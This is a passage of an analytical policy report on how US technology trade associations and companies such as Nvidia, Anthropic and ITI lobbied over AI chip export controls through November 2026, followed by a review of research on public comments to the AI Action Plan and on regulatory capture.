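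BIS never adopted a broad control on AI. In January 2020 it restricted one narrow product, software that automates the analysis of satellite and aerial images, without waiting for allies. The associations had largely secured the narrow scope they wanted, but not joint action with allies. When BIS later asked about "foundational" technologies, 19 associations, including ITI, BSA, CCIA and SIA, again asked it to define them narrowly and coordinate with allies, according to the XR Association's *XRA, Other Tech Trades Call for Restraint on New Export Control Measures*.

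### The chip rules of 2022 to 2024

On 7 October 2022, BIS restricted sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and the equipment for making advanced chips. It issued the rule without first proposing it, and no ally joined it that day.

In its *SIA Statement on New Export Controls* (2022), the Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA) said it understood the goal of national security and asked for targeted rules, made in collaboration with international partners, to "help level the playing field". In later comments, summarised in *SIA Comments*, it described what it calls a virtuous cycle, in which American chip companies spend about a fifth of their revenue on research, so sales abroad pay for the next generation of chips.

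The Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA) partly got the allied controls it wanted. Japan and the Netherlands, which make much of the world's chipmaking equipment, introduced their own restrictions in 2023. But the American rules also became broader that October, when BIS extended them to slower chips that Nvidia had designed for China to stay under the original limits. SIA's tone hardened, and its *SIA Statement on New Export Controls* (2023) warned that "overly broad, unilateral controls" could harm American chip companies without advancing security. SEMI, which represents the makers of chipmaking equipment and materials, mentioned the risks of "unilateral and broad controls" but promised only to keep evaluating them, according to EP&T Magazine's *SEMI issues statement on U.S. export controls* (2023).

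A further update in December 2024 added 140 companies to the Entity List and exempted countries whose own controls matched American goals, such as Japan and the Netherlands, according to CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls*. This was close to what the associations had requested in 2019, except that the US set the terms and its allies decided whether to match them.

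Security advocates thought the update was too weak. John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House committee on China, complained that it let some factories run by blacklisted companies keep receiving American technology. He named SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, and said Huawei could still use its network of factories to evade the rules (Select Committee on the CCP, *Moolenaar Urges Raimondo to Close Dangerous Loopholes in New Export Control Rules*).

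### The diffusion rule

The Biden administration's last big chip rule, the Export Control Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, sorted the world's countries into three groups. Eighteen close allies could buy advanced chips almost freely, while China and other countries under US arms embargoes could buy practically none. The rule capped about 120 countries in between at the equivalent of roughly 50,000 Nvidia H100 chips each through 2027, with ways for trusted companies to buy more. It also controlled the weights of the most advanced closed models.

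TechNet, CCIA, ITI, SIA and SIIA opposed the proposed export controls on advanced AI chips before they were public, in a letter to the White House dated 20 December 2024 and published as SIIA's *Proposed Export Controls on Advanced AI Chips and Compute Framework* (2024). They said that country caps would push customers in Asia, Latin America and the Middle East towards Chinese suppliers, and that exporters would have to add up global sales, including those of their foreign competitors, to know whether a country had reached its cap. They also doubted that BIS had the staff to run a worldwide licensing system.

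The last point was a fair criticism of an agency that was already short of money. The complaint about sales data was weaker, because BIS issues the licences and can count them itself. The associations also objected that officials had classified the rule as "not economically significant", which avoided a fuller review, although the threshold for significance was only $200 million. That classification is hard to defend for a rule that limited worldwide sales of AI chips.

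In early January ITI wrote to the Commerce Secretary that the limits were arbitrary and would hand the global market to competitors, as Freifeld reported for Reuters. On 13 January ITI, SIA, SEMI and three other groups asked President Biden to stop issuing last-minute rules, in a letter published as NFTC's *Export Controls Rulemaking* (2025). They called the haste an "unprecedented abandonment of time-honored regulatory norms". The administration had published the diffusion rule earlier that day, so the letter could only affect later rules, and BIS issued another chip rule within days.

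Most of the diffusion rule was due to apply from May. In April SIA told BIS that the controls would affect "a vast array of mainstream computing projects", including some that use less advanced chips, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Chip Industry Group Urges BIS to Revisit Burdensome AI Diffusion Rule* (2025). In May the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule and would replace it.

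The withdrawal of the diffusion rule was the associations' clearest victory on exports, though foreign governments had also protested against the rule and the new administration was cancelling many of its predecessor's AI policies. The associations had asked for certainty as well as fewer rules, but no replacement appeared for 18 months, and companies were unsure which parts of the old rule still applied. In May 2026, BIS had to explain that the headquarters test, which predated the diffusion rule, was still in force.

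### Where companies broke ranks

Nvidia attacked the diffusion rule from the day it came out, calling it misguided. Anthropic supported the rule, and in April 2025 it asked BIS to keep it but lower the number of chips that a buyer in the middle group of countries could order without a licence, from about 1,700 H100s a year. It argued that smugglers could place many small orders to avoid the licence requirement, and mentioned cases of people hiding chips in fake baby bumps and packing them with live lobsters. Nvidia replied that American firms should focus on innovation instead of telling "tall tales".

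Microsoft wanted the AI Diffusion Rule's country caps removed but its security standards for data centres kept. This makes sense for a cloud company that builds data centres in many of the capped countries and could meet the standards more easily than a small competitor. Oracle wanted the whole rule withdrawn. In March 2025, OpenAI proposed keeping the rule's three groups of countries but moving more countries into the top group if they committed to "democratic" AI. In May, its chief executive, Sam Altman, told senators that he was glad to see the rule go, although some limits would still be necessary.

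TechNet had signed the December letter against the rule that Anthropic, its own member, went on to defend.

Each company's position suits its business. Nvidia sells chips and wants more buyers. Anthropic buys computing power and competes with Chinese labs, so tight export controls hurt its rivals and may leave more chips for it. Its stated worry may still be sincere, and it has also supported laws, such as the one in Illinois, that impose costs on it.

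The GAIN AI Act would have required chipmakers to offer advanced chips to American customers before selling them to China and other countries under arms embargoes. The Wall Street Journal reported in November 2025 that Microsoft and Amazon backed the bill, as Anthropic did. Nvidia said it would solve a problem that didn't exist, because the company never deprived American customers in order to serve others. The cloud companies had sided with Nvidia against the diffusion rule, which limited where they could build, but the GAIN AI Act would have restricted their supplier and given them priority for chips.

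### The bills of 2025

ITI had already opposed the GAIN AI Act in September. In a letter to the leaders of Congress, ITI (2025) dealt with four proposals.

| Proposal | What it would do | What ITI asked for | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIN AI Act | Give American buyers priority over buyers in China | Rejection | Passed the Senate in its defence bill; left out of the final version in December 2025 |
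| Chip Security Act | Require exported AI chips to have a way of verifying their location | A study of location verification first | Still before Congress in September 2026 |
| Remote Access Security Act | Let BIS control remote use of chips through the cloud | Narrower scope | House passed it in January 2026 |
| Larger BIS budget | $122 million more | Approval | $44 million more |

ITI's membership included Microsoft and Amazon in January 2025. According to the footnote describing ITI, the letter reflects members' collective opinions "and not the position of any one company". That caveat mattered because two of ITI's largest members were reported to favour one of the bills it opposed. Members had therefore disagreed with ITI before Anthropic left over three export bills a year later, but Anthropic was the first to leave over such a disagreement.

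ITI argued against the Chip Security Act that Chinese chipmakers could advertise their products as "tracking-free", as Europeans had once advertised satellites. A customer in Brazil might then prefer a slower Chinese chip to one that the US government could locate. Supporters of the act reply that BIS has few ways to find out whether a chip that went to Malaysia is still there. A location check would not stop a Malaysian company from renting its chips to a Chinese firm, but it would make it harder for the company to ship them to Shenzhen.

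ITI accepted the idea of controls on cloud access if Congress limited them to areas of concern such as computing power, quantum science and malicious cyber activity. Sponsors of the Remote Access Security Act argued that Chinese companies were using offshore data centres to get round the chip rules, according to Mondaq's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act*. Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* explains that the bill would close what many saw as a gap in BIS's legal powers.

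In September 2025 BIS extended its Entity List restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed firms. BSA, whose members would have to trace their customers' owners, proposed compliance tools and safe harbours, which protect companies that follow set steps. BIS suspended the rule for a year in November 2025, after trade talks in which China paused its own restrictions on rare earths, according to the National Law Review's *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" for One Year, Effective November 10* (2025). BSA's comments therefore probably had little to do with the suspension. In August 2026 BSA was still asking BIS what would happen when the year ended.

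### ITI's testimony of June 2026

Flynn's testimony to the Senate Banking Committee on 11 June 2026 is the fullest statement of the associations' current position on export controls. He made four main requests on exports and did not ask Congress to lift any existing control.

First, he supported a $215 million increase in BIS's budget for 2027, which he described as a 90% rise, implying a budget of roughly $240 million before the increase. He argued that licence delays, or even the fear of them, make foreign customers doubt American suppliers. He also supported five bills on BIS's licensing, staffing and enforcement. A bigger budget would remove one of the associations' objections to the diffusion rule, which was that BIS couldn't run it. Exporters can support the increase because it would speed up licences, and security advocates can support it because it would pay for more inspectors.

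He then asked Congress not to require chip tracking by statute, saying it "should not attempt to play BIS's role" by fixing technical limits that would be out of date in a few years. He also said that a tracking mandate would feed fears abroad of American government control, and cited a European proposal prompted by worries about a US "kill switch". Only the second objection would also apply to a tracking rule issued by BIS. ITI accepts that companies sometimes have good commercial reasons to verify a chip's location, but it opposes requiring them to do so.

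Flynn wanted tighter controls on chipmaking equipment, as long as allies adopted them too, and he asked the government to negotiate matching controls with them. American companies can't sell certain machines to China, but he said that firms in allied countries can, including to companies on the Entity List. His example was deep ultraviolet lithography, which prints circuit patterns on silicon with short-wavelength light. China has used deep ultraviolet machines from allied countries both to make AI chips and to work towards its own version of a more advanced method, extreme ultraviolet lithography.

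This request would help both security and ITI's American members, and it fits what SIA had said since 2019. Its weakness is that if an ally refuses, tightening American rules alone or pressuring the ally would bring back the measures ITI dislikes, while waiting would let the sales continue. In September ITI asked Congress to drop three bills that included tighter controls on equipment, so it evidently preferred negotiation to legislation.

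ITI's last request was for Congress to pass the Full AI Stack Export Promotion Act, which would make the American AI Exports Program permanent. The program helps companies sell American chips, models and cloud services abroad as a package. Flynn called this a way to reduce other countries' use of Chinese AI.

Models came up only briefly. Flynn said it was "deeply concerning" that adversaries were copying closed American models through distillation (training a model on a stronger one's outputs), and called the practice theft. He wanted companies and government to share information better, and any law to be drafted carefully. Chip controls can't prevent distillation, because it happens through a model's ordinary interface.

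### The case for tight controls

Supporters of controls point out that training and running the most capable models takes huge numbers of advanced chips. Governments can't easily stop ideas from crossing borders, but they can count chips, and few companies can make them. Amodei argued in January 2025 that well-enforced controls could determine whether China obtained the millions of chips he thought very powerful AI would require in 2026 or 2027. On this view, the controls only have to work during the years when AI becomes militarily important.

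CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026), a report on BIS's latest rule, linked the controls to growing concern about AI's capabilities in hacking and bioweapon design. Advocates of the controls therefore see exceptions as the main problem, since even one Chinese lab with enough computing power may be able to pose these dangers.

The associations usually respond with a longer-term argument that sales fund research, research keeps American chips ahead, and the US is safer if the world runs on American chips rather than Chinese ones. Both arguments could be right if controls slow China for five years but strengthen its chip industry over fifteen.

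### Does the market-share argument hold?

In its September 2025 letter, ITI cited a Financial Times report that China was trying to triple its output of AI chips, and a Chinese chip executive who said domestic output "won't be an issue for long". ITI called the surge a "direct reaction" to American controls.

A tripling is hard to judge without the starting figure. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year and that most or all of them would go to customers in China. Tripling that would give 600,000. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that by 11 May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers. Kessler's figure covers only Huawei and comes from an agency that wants its controls to look effective, and some outside estimates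 were several times higher. Even so, if China uses nearly all its own chips, it has few to sell to Brazil, so it would need some years to fill the vacuum ITI fears in other markets.

The claim that controls caused the surge is only partly convincing. Restrictions surely made China's plans for self-sufficiency in chips more urgent, but China had announced those plans long before October 2022. ITI also wrote in the same letter that China's goal was to eliminate American technology from its own systems. If China will pursue that goal whatever Washington does, selling it more chips will not keep the market for American companies for long.

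In December 2025, after months of lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, the administration agreed to let Nvidia sell H200s to approved Chinese customers. BIS changed its policy from refusing such licences to reviewing each case. It required buyers to screen their own customers so that banned users could not gain remote access, according to Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026). Nvidia got this concession directly from the president, and no association letter had obtained it. Yet none of the approved chips had shipped by May 2026, and Nvidia later said it had halted H200 shipments to China. Loosening the control did not bring the sales back, though the cause could have been Beijing, the licence conditions or something else.

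The argument about research money is sound in principle, but ITI's figure overstates the sales at risk. Flynn told the Senate that about three-quarters of American chip companies' sales in 2023 were outside the US. Most of those sales were of chips the controls don't cover or to countries they barely affect. A company with $10 billion in revenue that spends a fifth of it on research, which SIA says is typical, would see its research budget fall from $2 billion to $1.8 billion if controls reduced its revenue by $1 billion. It would lose nothing if it could sell the same chips elsewhere, which is likely when AI companies are short of them.

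ITI's best evidence concerns equipment and supports tighter controls. If China still relies on allied lithography machines to make AI chips, its industry is not yet self-sufficient, and cutting off that supply would slow it. But if only American companies follow the controls, companies elsewhere will make the sales instead, as SIA predicted in 2019.

The satellite precedent is the strongest support for the associations' market-share argument, but Europe already had companies that could build good satellites. The main alternative supplier of AI chips is China, which was short of them. The argument is therefore weaker for AI chips today than it was for satellites, though it is likely to get stronger as Chinese factories expand.

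### The November 2026 rule

On 16 November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released, without prior consultation, an interim final rule that took effect three days later. BIS announced in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule. One expert said he had never seen a BIS rule that BIS didn't write (Stan, *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, 2026). Five months earlier, the Information Technology Industry Council (ITI) had told senators to let BIS do its job, but it was warning them about Congress rather than the White House.

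The rule followed weeks of scandal over Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company and major Nvidia customer that already faced allegations of helping to supply restricted chips to China. Huang resigned over his relationship with a former Megaspeed executive whom US officials suspected of being a Chinese intelligence asset. He returned 11 days later, after President Trump lobbied Nvidia's board.

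Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that an exporter now needs a licence if it knows that advanced chips will go into a data centre that provides significant computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country. "Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the precision of its calculations. An H200 is rated at about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 H200s. Linked data centres count as one, so a company can't stay under the threshold by splitting the chips between them.

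Exporters also need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. Buyers headquartered in the US are exempt if the exporter files monthly reports.

The order for 1,000 chips in Malaysia now needs a licence on both grounds. If the Chinese firm rents only 500, the order is below the threshold but still needs a licence because it is going there. If Microsoft builds the data centre, the destination no longer matters, but renting all 1,000 chips to the Chinese firm would still require a licence.

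At the same time, BIS formally abolished most of the diffusion rule, including its control on model weights. The replacement is narrower in most respects, with new licence requirements for five countries instead of caps on about 120. But it is probably stricter for a small buyer in Malaysia. Under the diffusion rule, a Malaysian company with no Chinese owner could have ordered 1,000 H200s without a licence, through an exemption Anthropic had wanted to shrink. The new rule removes many of the old exceptions.

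Security advocates welcomed the rule. In the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), Moolenaar called it an important step and said that America's most advanced chips were "simply not for sale to our foremost enemy". That is true of Nvidia's newest chips, but the Commerce Department had approved 75,000 chips for Alibaba alone. If those were all H200s, they would be about a hundred times the threshold at which renting now needs a licence.

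SIA's chief executive, Michael Robbins, responded the same day, according to Targeted News Service, but detailed comments from industry are not due until 19 January 2027. The associations' earlier filings suggest which parts of the rule they may support or oppose. The rule targets computing power above a threshold, which is roughly the narrowing ITI had requested for remote-access controls. But BIS skipped consultation, which six associations had accused the Biden administration of abandoning. All five countries are in Asia or Latin America, where the December 2024 letter had warned against restricting sales. Data centres must also check who directly or indirectly owns their customers, a duty similar to the cloud checks that the coalition against SB 1047 opposed.

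Trade association members may find it difficult to agree on a comment. The exemption for American buyers favours Amazon, Microsoft and Google, which can keep equipping data centres in Malaysia while a local competitor waits for a licence. Nvidia would rather sell to both the American companies and their local competitors. Smaller cloud companies and chip factories face new checks without a similar advantage.

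Congress may go further before the comments are submitted. Lau and colleagues reported on 1 December that the Nvidia scandal had prompted both parties to push for stricter controls in the year-end defence bill. ITI had tried to keep such controls out of that bill.

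## What comparative studies of the filings show

In February 2025 the White House asked the public what should go into a national AI Action Plan. Companies, associations and campaigners answered the same question within about five weeks, so their letters are easier to compare than letters about different bills in different years. On 24 April the government published 10,068 responses.

### How the Harvard study worked

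Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka (2025) closely read 45 of the responses for *The People Have Spoken*, a Harvard Kennedy School working paper. Six of the 45 came from industry associations: BSA, the US Chamber, Chamber of Progress, Business Roundtable, the Global Data Alliance and the AI Alliance. They also used a language model, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, to sort the whole set.

The model assigned each respondent to "Big Tech", "Small Tech" or "Civil Society" and gave each comment up to two of six labels, which the authors call worldviews:

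- Accelerationists want speed and little regulation.
- Responsible AI advocates want fairness, accountability and transparency.
- Open AI innovators want freely available models and data.
- Safety advocates want to prevent catastrophes.
- Public interest AI covers rights, consent and fair access.
- National security hawks treat AI as a strategic asset.

The model discarded 485 comments as unserious, off-topic or too vague, such as a request for data centres in Utah. That left 16 comments from Big Tech, 249 from Small Tech and 9,318 from Civil Society. The Civil Society group is no use for studying trade associations, because the model's instructions placed every association in it, whatever its industry. BSA therefore shares a category with the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), JPMorgan Chase and thousands of private individuals. Only the close reading can show how associations differ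 from campaigners, and it left out ITI, TechNet, CCIA, SIIA and NetChoice.

The labels are also questionable. In an early test, Gemini and OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo agreed on about 99% of the groups and 85% of the worldviews, but this does not show whether a careful human reader would agree with them. The researchers rewrote the instructions afterwards. Under the final instructions, a comment that stresses American leadership in international competition is labelled a national security hawk's. But NITRD, the federal computing-research programme that collected the comments, had described the plan as a way to sustain "America's AI dominance", so a company could get that label just by answering the question.

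Even so, the study is more transparent than the review of the 2023 accountability comments, because its authors name every organisation whose filings they read closely and publish the instructions they gave the model.

### A divided industry

The paper's main finding is that the private sector is "far from monolithic". OpenAI, Meta and Amazon were accelerationists. Microsoft and IBM favoured voluntary frameworks to build public trust, and Anthropic was nearly alone in wanting compulsory safety tests. Venture capital firms were the most hostile to regulation. One, True Ventures, called state requirements for algorithmic impact assessments a "gut punch to startups".

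The study found that associations sounded more like the established technology companies than like the investors. This is partly because it counted the National Venture Capital Association, a trade association, as venture capital, which removed one of the most deregulatory organizations from the association group.

IBM's letter recommended voluntary impact assessments, and the paper describes BSA as backing voluntary accountability mechanisms, although both had asked Congress for mandatory assessments in 2023. They may have changed their minds, or they may have seen no point in asking the Trump administration for a mandate.

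### State laws, testing, energy and foreign rules

Three days before the deadline, 14 organisations wrote to President Trump about the plan's international side. They included the National Foreign Trade Council, which published the letter (NFTC, 2025), TechNet, CCIA, SIIA, CTA and the US Chamber, but not ITI or BSA. The signatories called the EU's AI rules "highly prescriptive" and feared that other countries would copy them. They also wanted the administration to oppose foreign limits on data flows and foreign demands for source code or model weights. They said foreign governments should use existing law where possible and write AI-specific rules only where there were gaps, which was much the same advice the associations had given Washington in 2016.

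The table compares these requests with others that the Harvard authors and an early survey by IAPP quote or describe.

| Issue | Associations | OpenAI | Google | Anthropic | Civil society |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State laws | Federal override | Federal override | Federal override for laws affecting frontier models | Not quoted | EFF pointed to states' work on fairness |
| Testing models | Voluntary evaluations and standards | Voluntary partnership with government | Published model cards and technical reports | Compulsory if there is evidence of critical national-security risks | Leadership Conference: enforceable bias audits |
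| Energy and infrastructure | More investment | Attract global funds to US-aligned projects | Not quoted | 50 gigawatts for AI by 2027 | Some individuals objected to environmental harm |
| Foreign policy | Oppose EU-style rules | Compete with China for investment | No "regulatory checkpoints" on model development | Press countries with chip smuggling to match US export controls | Not quoted |

Associations and Anthropic both wanted the government to keep working with labs on testing, but for different reasons. The 14 signatories of the March letter wanted voluntary evaluations partly so that foreign regulators would accept American models. Anthropic wanted to find out whether models were dangerous, and warned that the theft of a single frontier model could "collapse the export control regime". Anthropic was a member of TechNet when TechNet signed the letter.

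Agreement was widest on energy, probably because the companies were asking for help rather than accepting duties. Anthropic expected that training one frontier model would take about five gigawatts by 2027, so its target of about 50 gigawatts would have been enough to train ten at once. The Conference Board's *Future of AI Policy* reports that state and local governments also supported investment, but wanted communities to decide which projects went ahead.

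In March 2025, OpenAI and the associations held similar positions on state laws. A year later, OpenAI supported the Illinois audit law and TechNet objected to it, so findings from a single consultation can go out of date quickly.

### What the administration adopted

The administration published its AI Action Plan on 23 July 2025. IAPP's *AI in every home* compared the plan with comments from 755 organisations. The plan took up the commenters' requests for AI education, more energy and data centres, and cooperation between government and business. It left out copyright, a federal privacy law and safeguards for high-risk uses, all of which commenters had often raised. TechNet and the US Chamber had wanted a privacy law for years, so associations didn't get everything they asked for, though the plan did not cover legislation of any kind.

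The same analysis attributes one of the plan's most contentious ideas, steering federal AI funding away from states with restrictive AI laws, to the administration itself. The Harvard study had found that overriding state laws was central to industry's requests. Both findings can be right, since companies wanted a federal override and the White House, which could not enact one by itself, used funding instead.

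In *Whose Voice Counts?*, Karakanta, Christiansen and colleagues (2026) compared the letters with the plan using topic modelling, which finds groups of words that tend to appear together. They concluded that the plan mainly reflects the private sector's concerns about security, policy and development, and gives less weight to individuals' worries about AI's effect on their lives.

This is useful evidence about priorities, but it doesn't show positions, because a letter asking for tighter export controls and one asking for looser ones have the same topic. The administration had also settled its direction before anyone wrote in. According to NITRD, the plan was meant to ensure that "unnecessarily burdensome requirements do not hamper private sector AI innovation". The plan would probably have resembled industry's letters even if the White House hadn't read them.

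The number of responses to a consultation does not measure public opinion. Aaronson and Moreno found that individuals sent 36% of the responses to an Australian AI consultation and about three-quarters of those to the American one on open model weights. They attribute such differences to how each government designed and publicised its consultation, and to what worried people in each country.

### Interviews, hearings and news reports

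Regulatory capture happens when an industry bends regulation to its own benefit at the public's expense. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) credits the economist George Stigler with formalising the theory. Stigler wrote that regulation is usually "acquired by the industry". In his classic version, established companies want strict rules because they keep out competitors.

*How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, by Wei, Ezell and colleagues, draws on 17 interviews from early 2024 with congressional staff, academics, think-tank researchers and others. Most interviewees worried about weak AI rules or none, and only three discussed companies using rules against competitors. The concern about weak rules is consistent with the associations' filings, which have mostly asked for less regulation.

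Interviewees most often mentioned agenda-setting (15 interviews), which means steering officials towards some problems and away from others, and direct advocacy (13). A congressional staffer said trade associations generally lobbied against any regulation of general-purpose AI. A researcher thought "industry consensus" was by far the biggest channel of influence, because governments defer to it. If the researcher is right, an association's letter is valuable largely because its members appear to agree.

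Most interviewees did not think that companies had captured American AI policy. Under the study's definition, a policy is captured only if industry influence caused it and it harms the public interest, and that harm is hard to judge when interviewees named 14 different goals for regulation. The sample was small and not random, and it excluded anyone then working for a company that develops general-purpose models. The interviews also predate the fights over SB 1047 and federal preemption.

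Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, take a much darker view, calling capture an emergency. They listed 27 mechanisms of capture, from lobbying to "ethics washing", and found 249 instances in 100 news articles. Two researchers labelled each article separately. They chose exactly the same mechanisms for 21 articles and had none in common for 35, then settled their differences by discussion.

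The results also depend on how the articles were chosen. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the 25 articles drawn from those that researchers had shared with one another, but in only 3% of the 75 that the team found by a systematic search of Reuters coverage. The team says it did not try to measure the extent of capture, so its work is more useful as a catalogue of tactics than as a measure of how common those tactics are.

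Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, studied 15 hours of testimony by 21 witnesses at six Senate hearings in 2023 and 2024. She looked for assumptions about AI that had become common ground, including ideas of the public interest that industry had shaped. Comparing requested amendments would not reveal this kind of influence. It is also hard to prove, because a senator can believe that the US must beat China without having learned it from a lobbyist.

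### From comments to legal text

Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, counted the sources cited in 2,664 comments on 40 federal AI consultations. They left out form letters and comments shorter than two pages. In comments of equal length, trade associations and other coalitions cited about 1.7 times as many sources as individual companies. They cited 3.3 times as many legal sources, but not significantly more research. Tran and colleagues suggest a division of labour in which companies make informal arguments and their associations make legal ones.

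Tran and colleagues found that companies cited fewer sources in their public comments than universities, civil-society groups or associations did. They therefore found little support, in public comments alone, for some researchers' worry about "information capture", in which companies overwhelm officials with technical material.

The researchers also checked how often commenters cited their own research. Associations did so in only 7 of 443 cases, but this method would miss some industry-funded research. In 2016, the Internet Association and CCIA both cited a study that Facebook had paid for, which would not count as self-citation because its authors worked for neither group. The analysis also doesn't cover results, because many of the consultations have not led to a rule.

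The best example of a method that follows comments into the law comes from environmental regulation. In *Who Gets Heeded?*, Fan and Yao (2026) broke 36 proposed rules from the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) into separate duties, such as a deadline or a reporting requirement. They used a language model to help match 70,075 comments to the duties the comments addressed, then checked whether each duty changed in the final rule.

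The agency revised 69% of the duties that drew five or more commenters, and 51.5% of the rest. The difference within any single rule was too uncertain to mean much. Most revisions were to duties that had drawn no comments, and the agency revised duties that commenters opposed about as often as duties they supported.

If an association objects to ten duties and the agency changes seven, these figures suggest that about five would have changed without much comment from anyone. The letters might therefore account for two changes, though the association may claim all seven. The comparison is rough, since many revisions only reword a duty, and human checks showed that Fan and Yao's software was bad at telling a rewording from a real change. California deleted SB 53's audit requirement after BSA objected, which is much stronger evidence of influence than an edited sentence, though still not proof.

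Other research on federal rules is mixed. According to Tran and colleagues, Susan Webb Yackee and her co-authors found that businesses had disproportionate influence on final rules. But Alexander Love studied 854 rules and found that about two-thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text. Love thinks agencies cite comments partly to protect themselves in court. State legislators don't have to answer comments, so these results may not apply to the state bills that associations have fought hardest.

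### What the filings leave out

Comment letters don't cover private meetings. Wei and colleagues interviewed people who described salon dinners and informal conversations with officials, and they cite press reports that companies that support regulation in public are often less supportive in private. In Brussels, campaigners had to file freedom-of-information requests to get the amendments that Microsoft and Meta had proposed.

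The letters also omit members' dissent. ITI's 2025 letter against the GAIN AI Act named no members who disagreed, though Microsoft and Amazon reportedly backed the bill. Other disagreements have presumably stayed private.

It is hardest to establish what legislators would have done without the lobbying. As the political scientist Daniel Carpenter has argued, a rule that matches one group's wishes does not by itself prove capture. Comparing places where the lobbying was similar but the outcomes differed partly addresses this problem. Associations opposed audits in three states and lost only in Illinois, where OpenAI and Anthropic backed the bill. That suggests the labs' support mattered more than the associations' opposition, but three states is a very small sample, and Illinois acted last.

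### The case for industry expertise

This research partly supports the associations' claim that officials need their expertise. Wei and colleagues agree that some industry participation is inevitable and desirable. Tran and colleagues cite a survey of 115 former EPA regulators, who valued comments with data and technical recommendations. The associations' legal citations are also useful, because an agency has to fit any new rule into existing law.

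Universities and civil-society groups cited more than twice as many sources as companies did in filings of the same length, which weakens the claim that industry is the main source of evidence. But citation counts undervalue what companies know from experience. For example, only a chip exporter knows how its foreign customers react to location tracking, and it can't cite a journal article as proof.

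Officials can't easily check such claims either. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues about witnesses from a cryptocurrency exchange who mixed useful knowledge with points that suited their employer. Wei and colleagues recommend paying for more technical expertise in government and civil society, so that people there can tell the two apart. Associations might benefit too, because the staffer thought that offices with more expertise were sometimes less likely to write the most extreme regulations.
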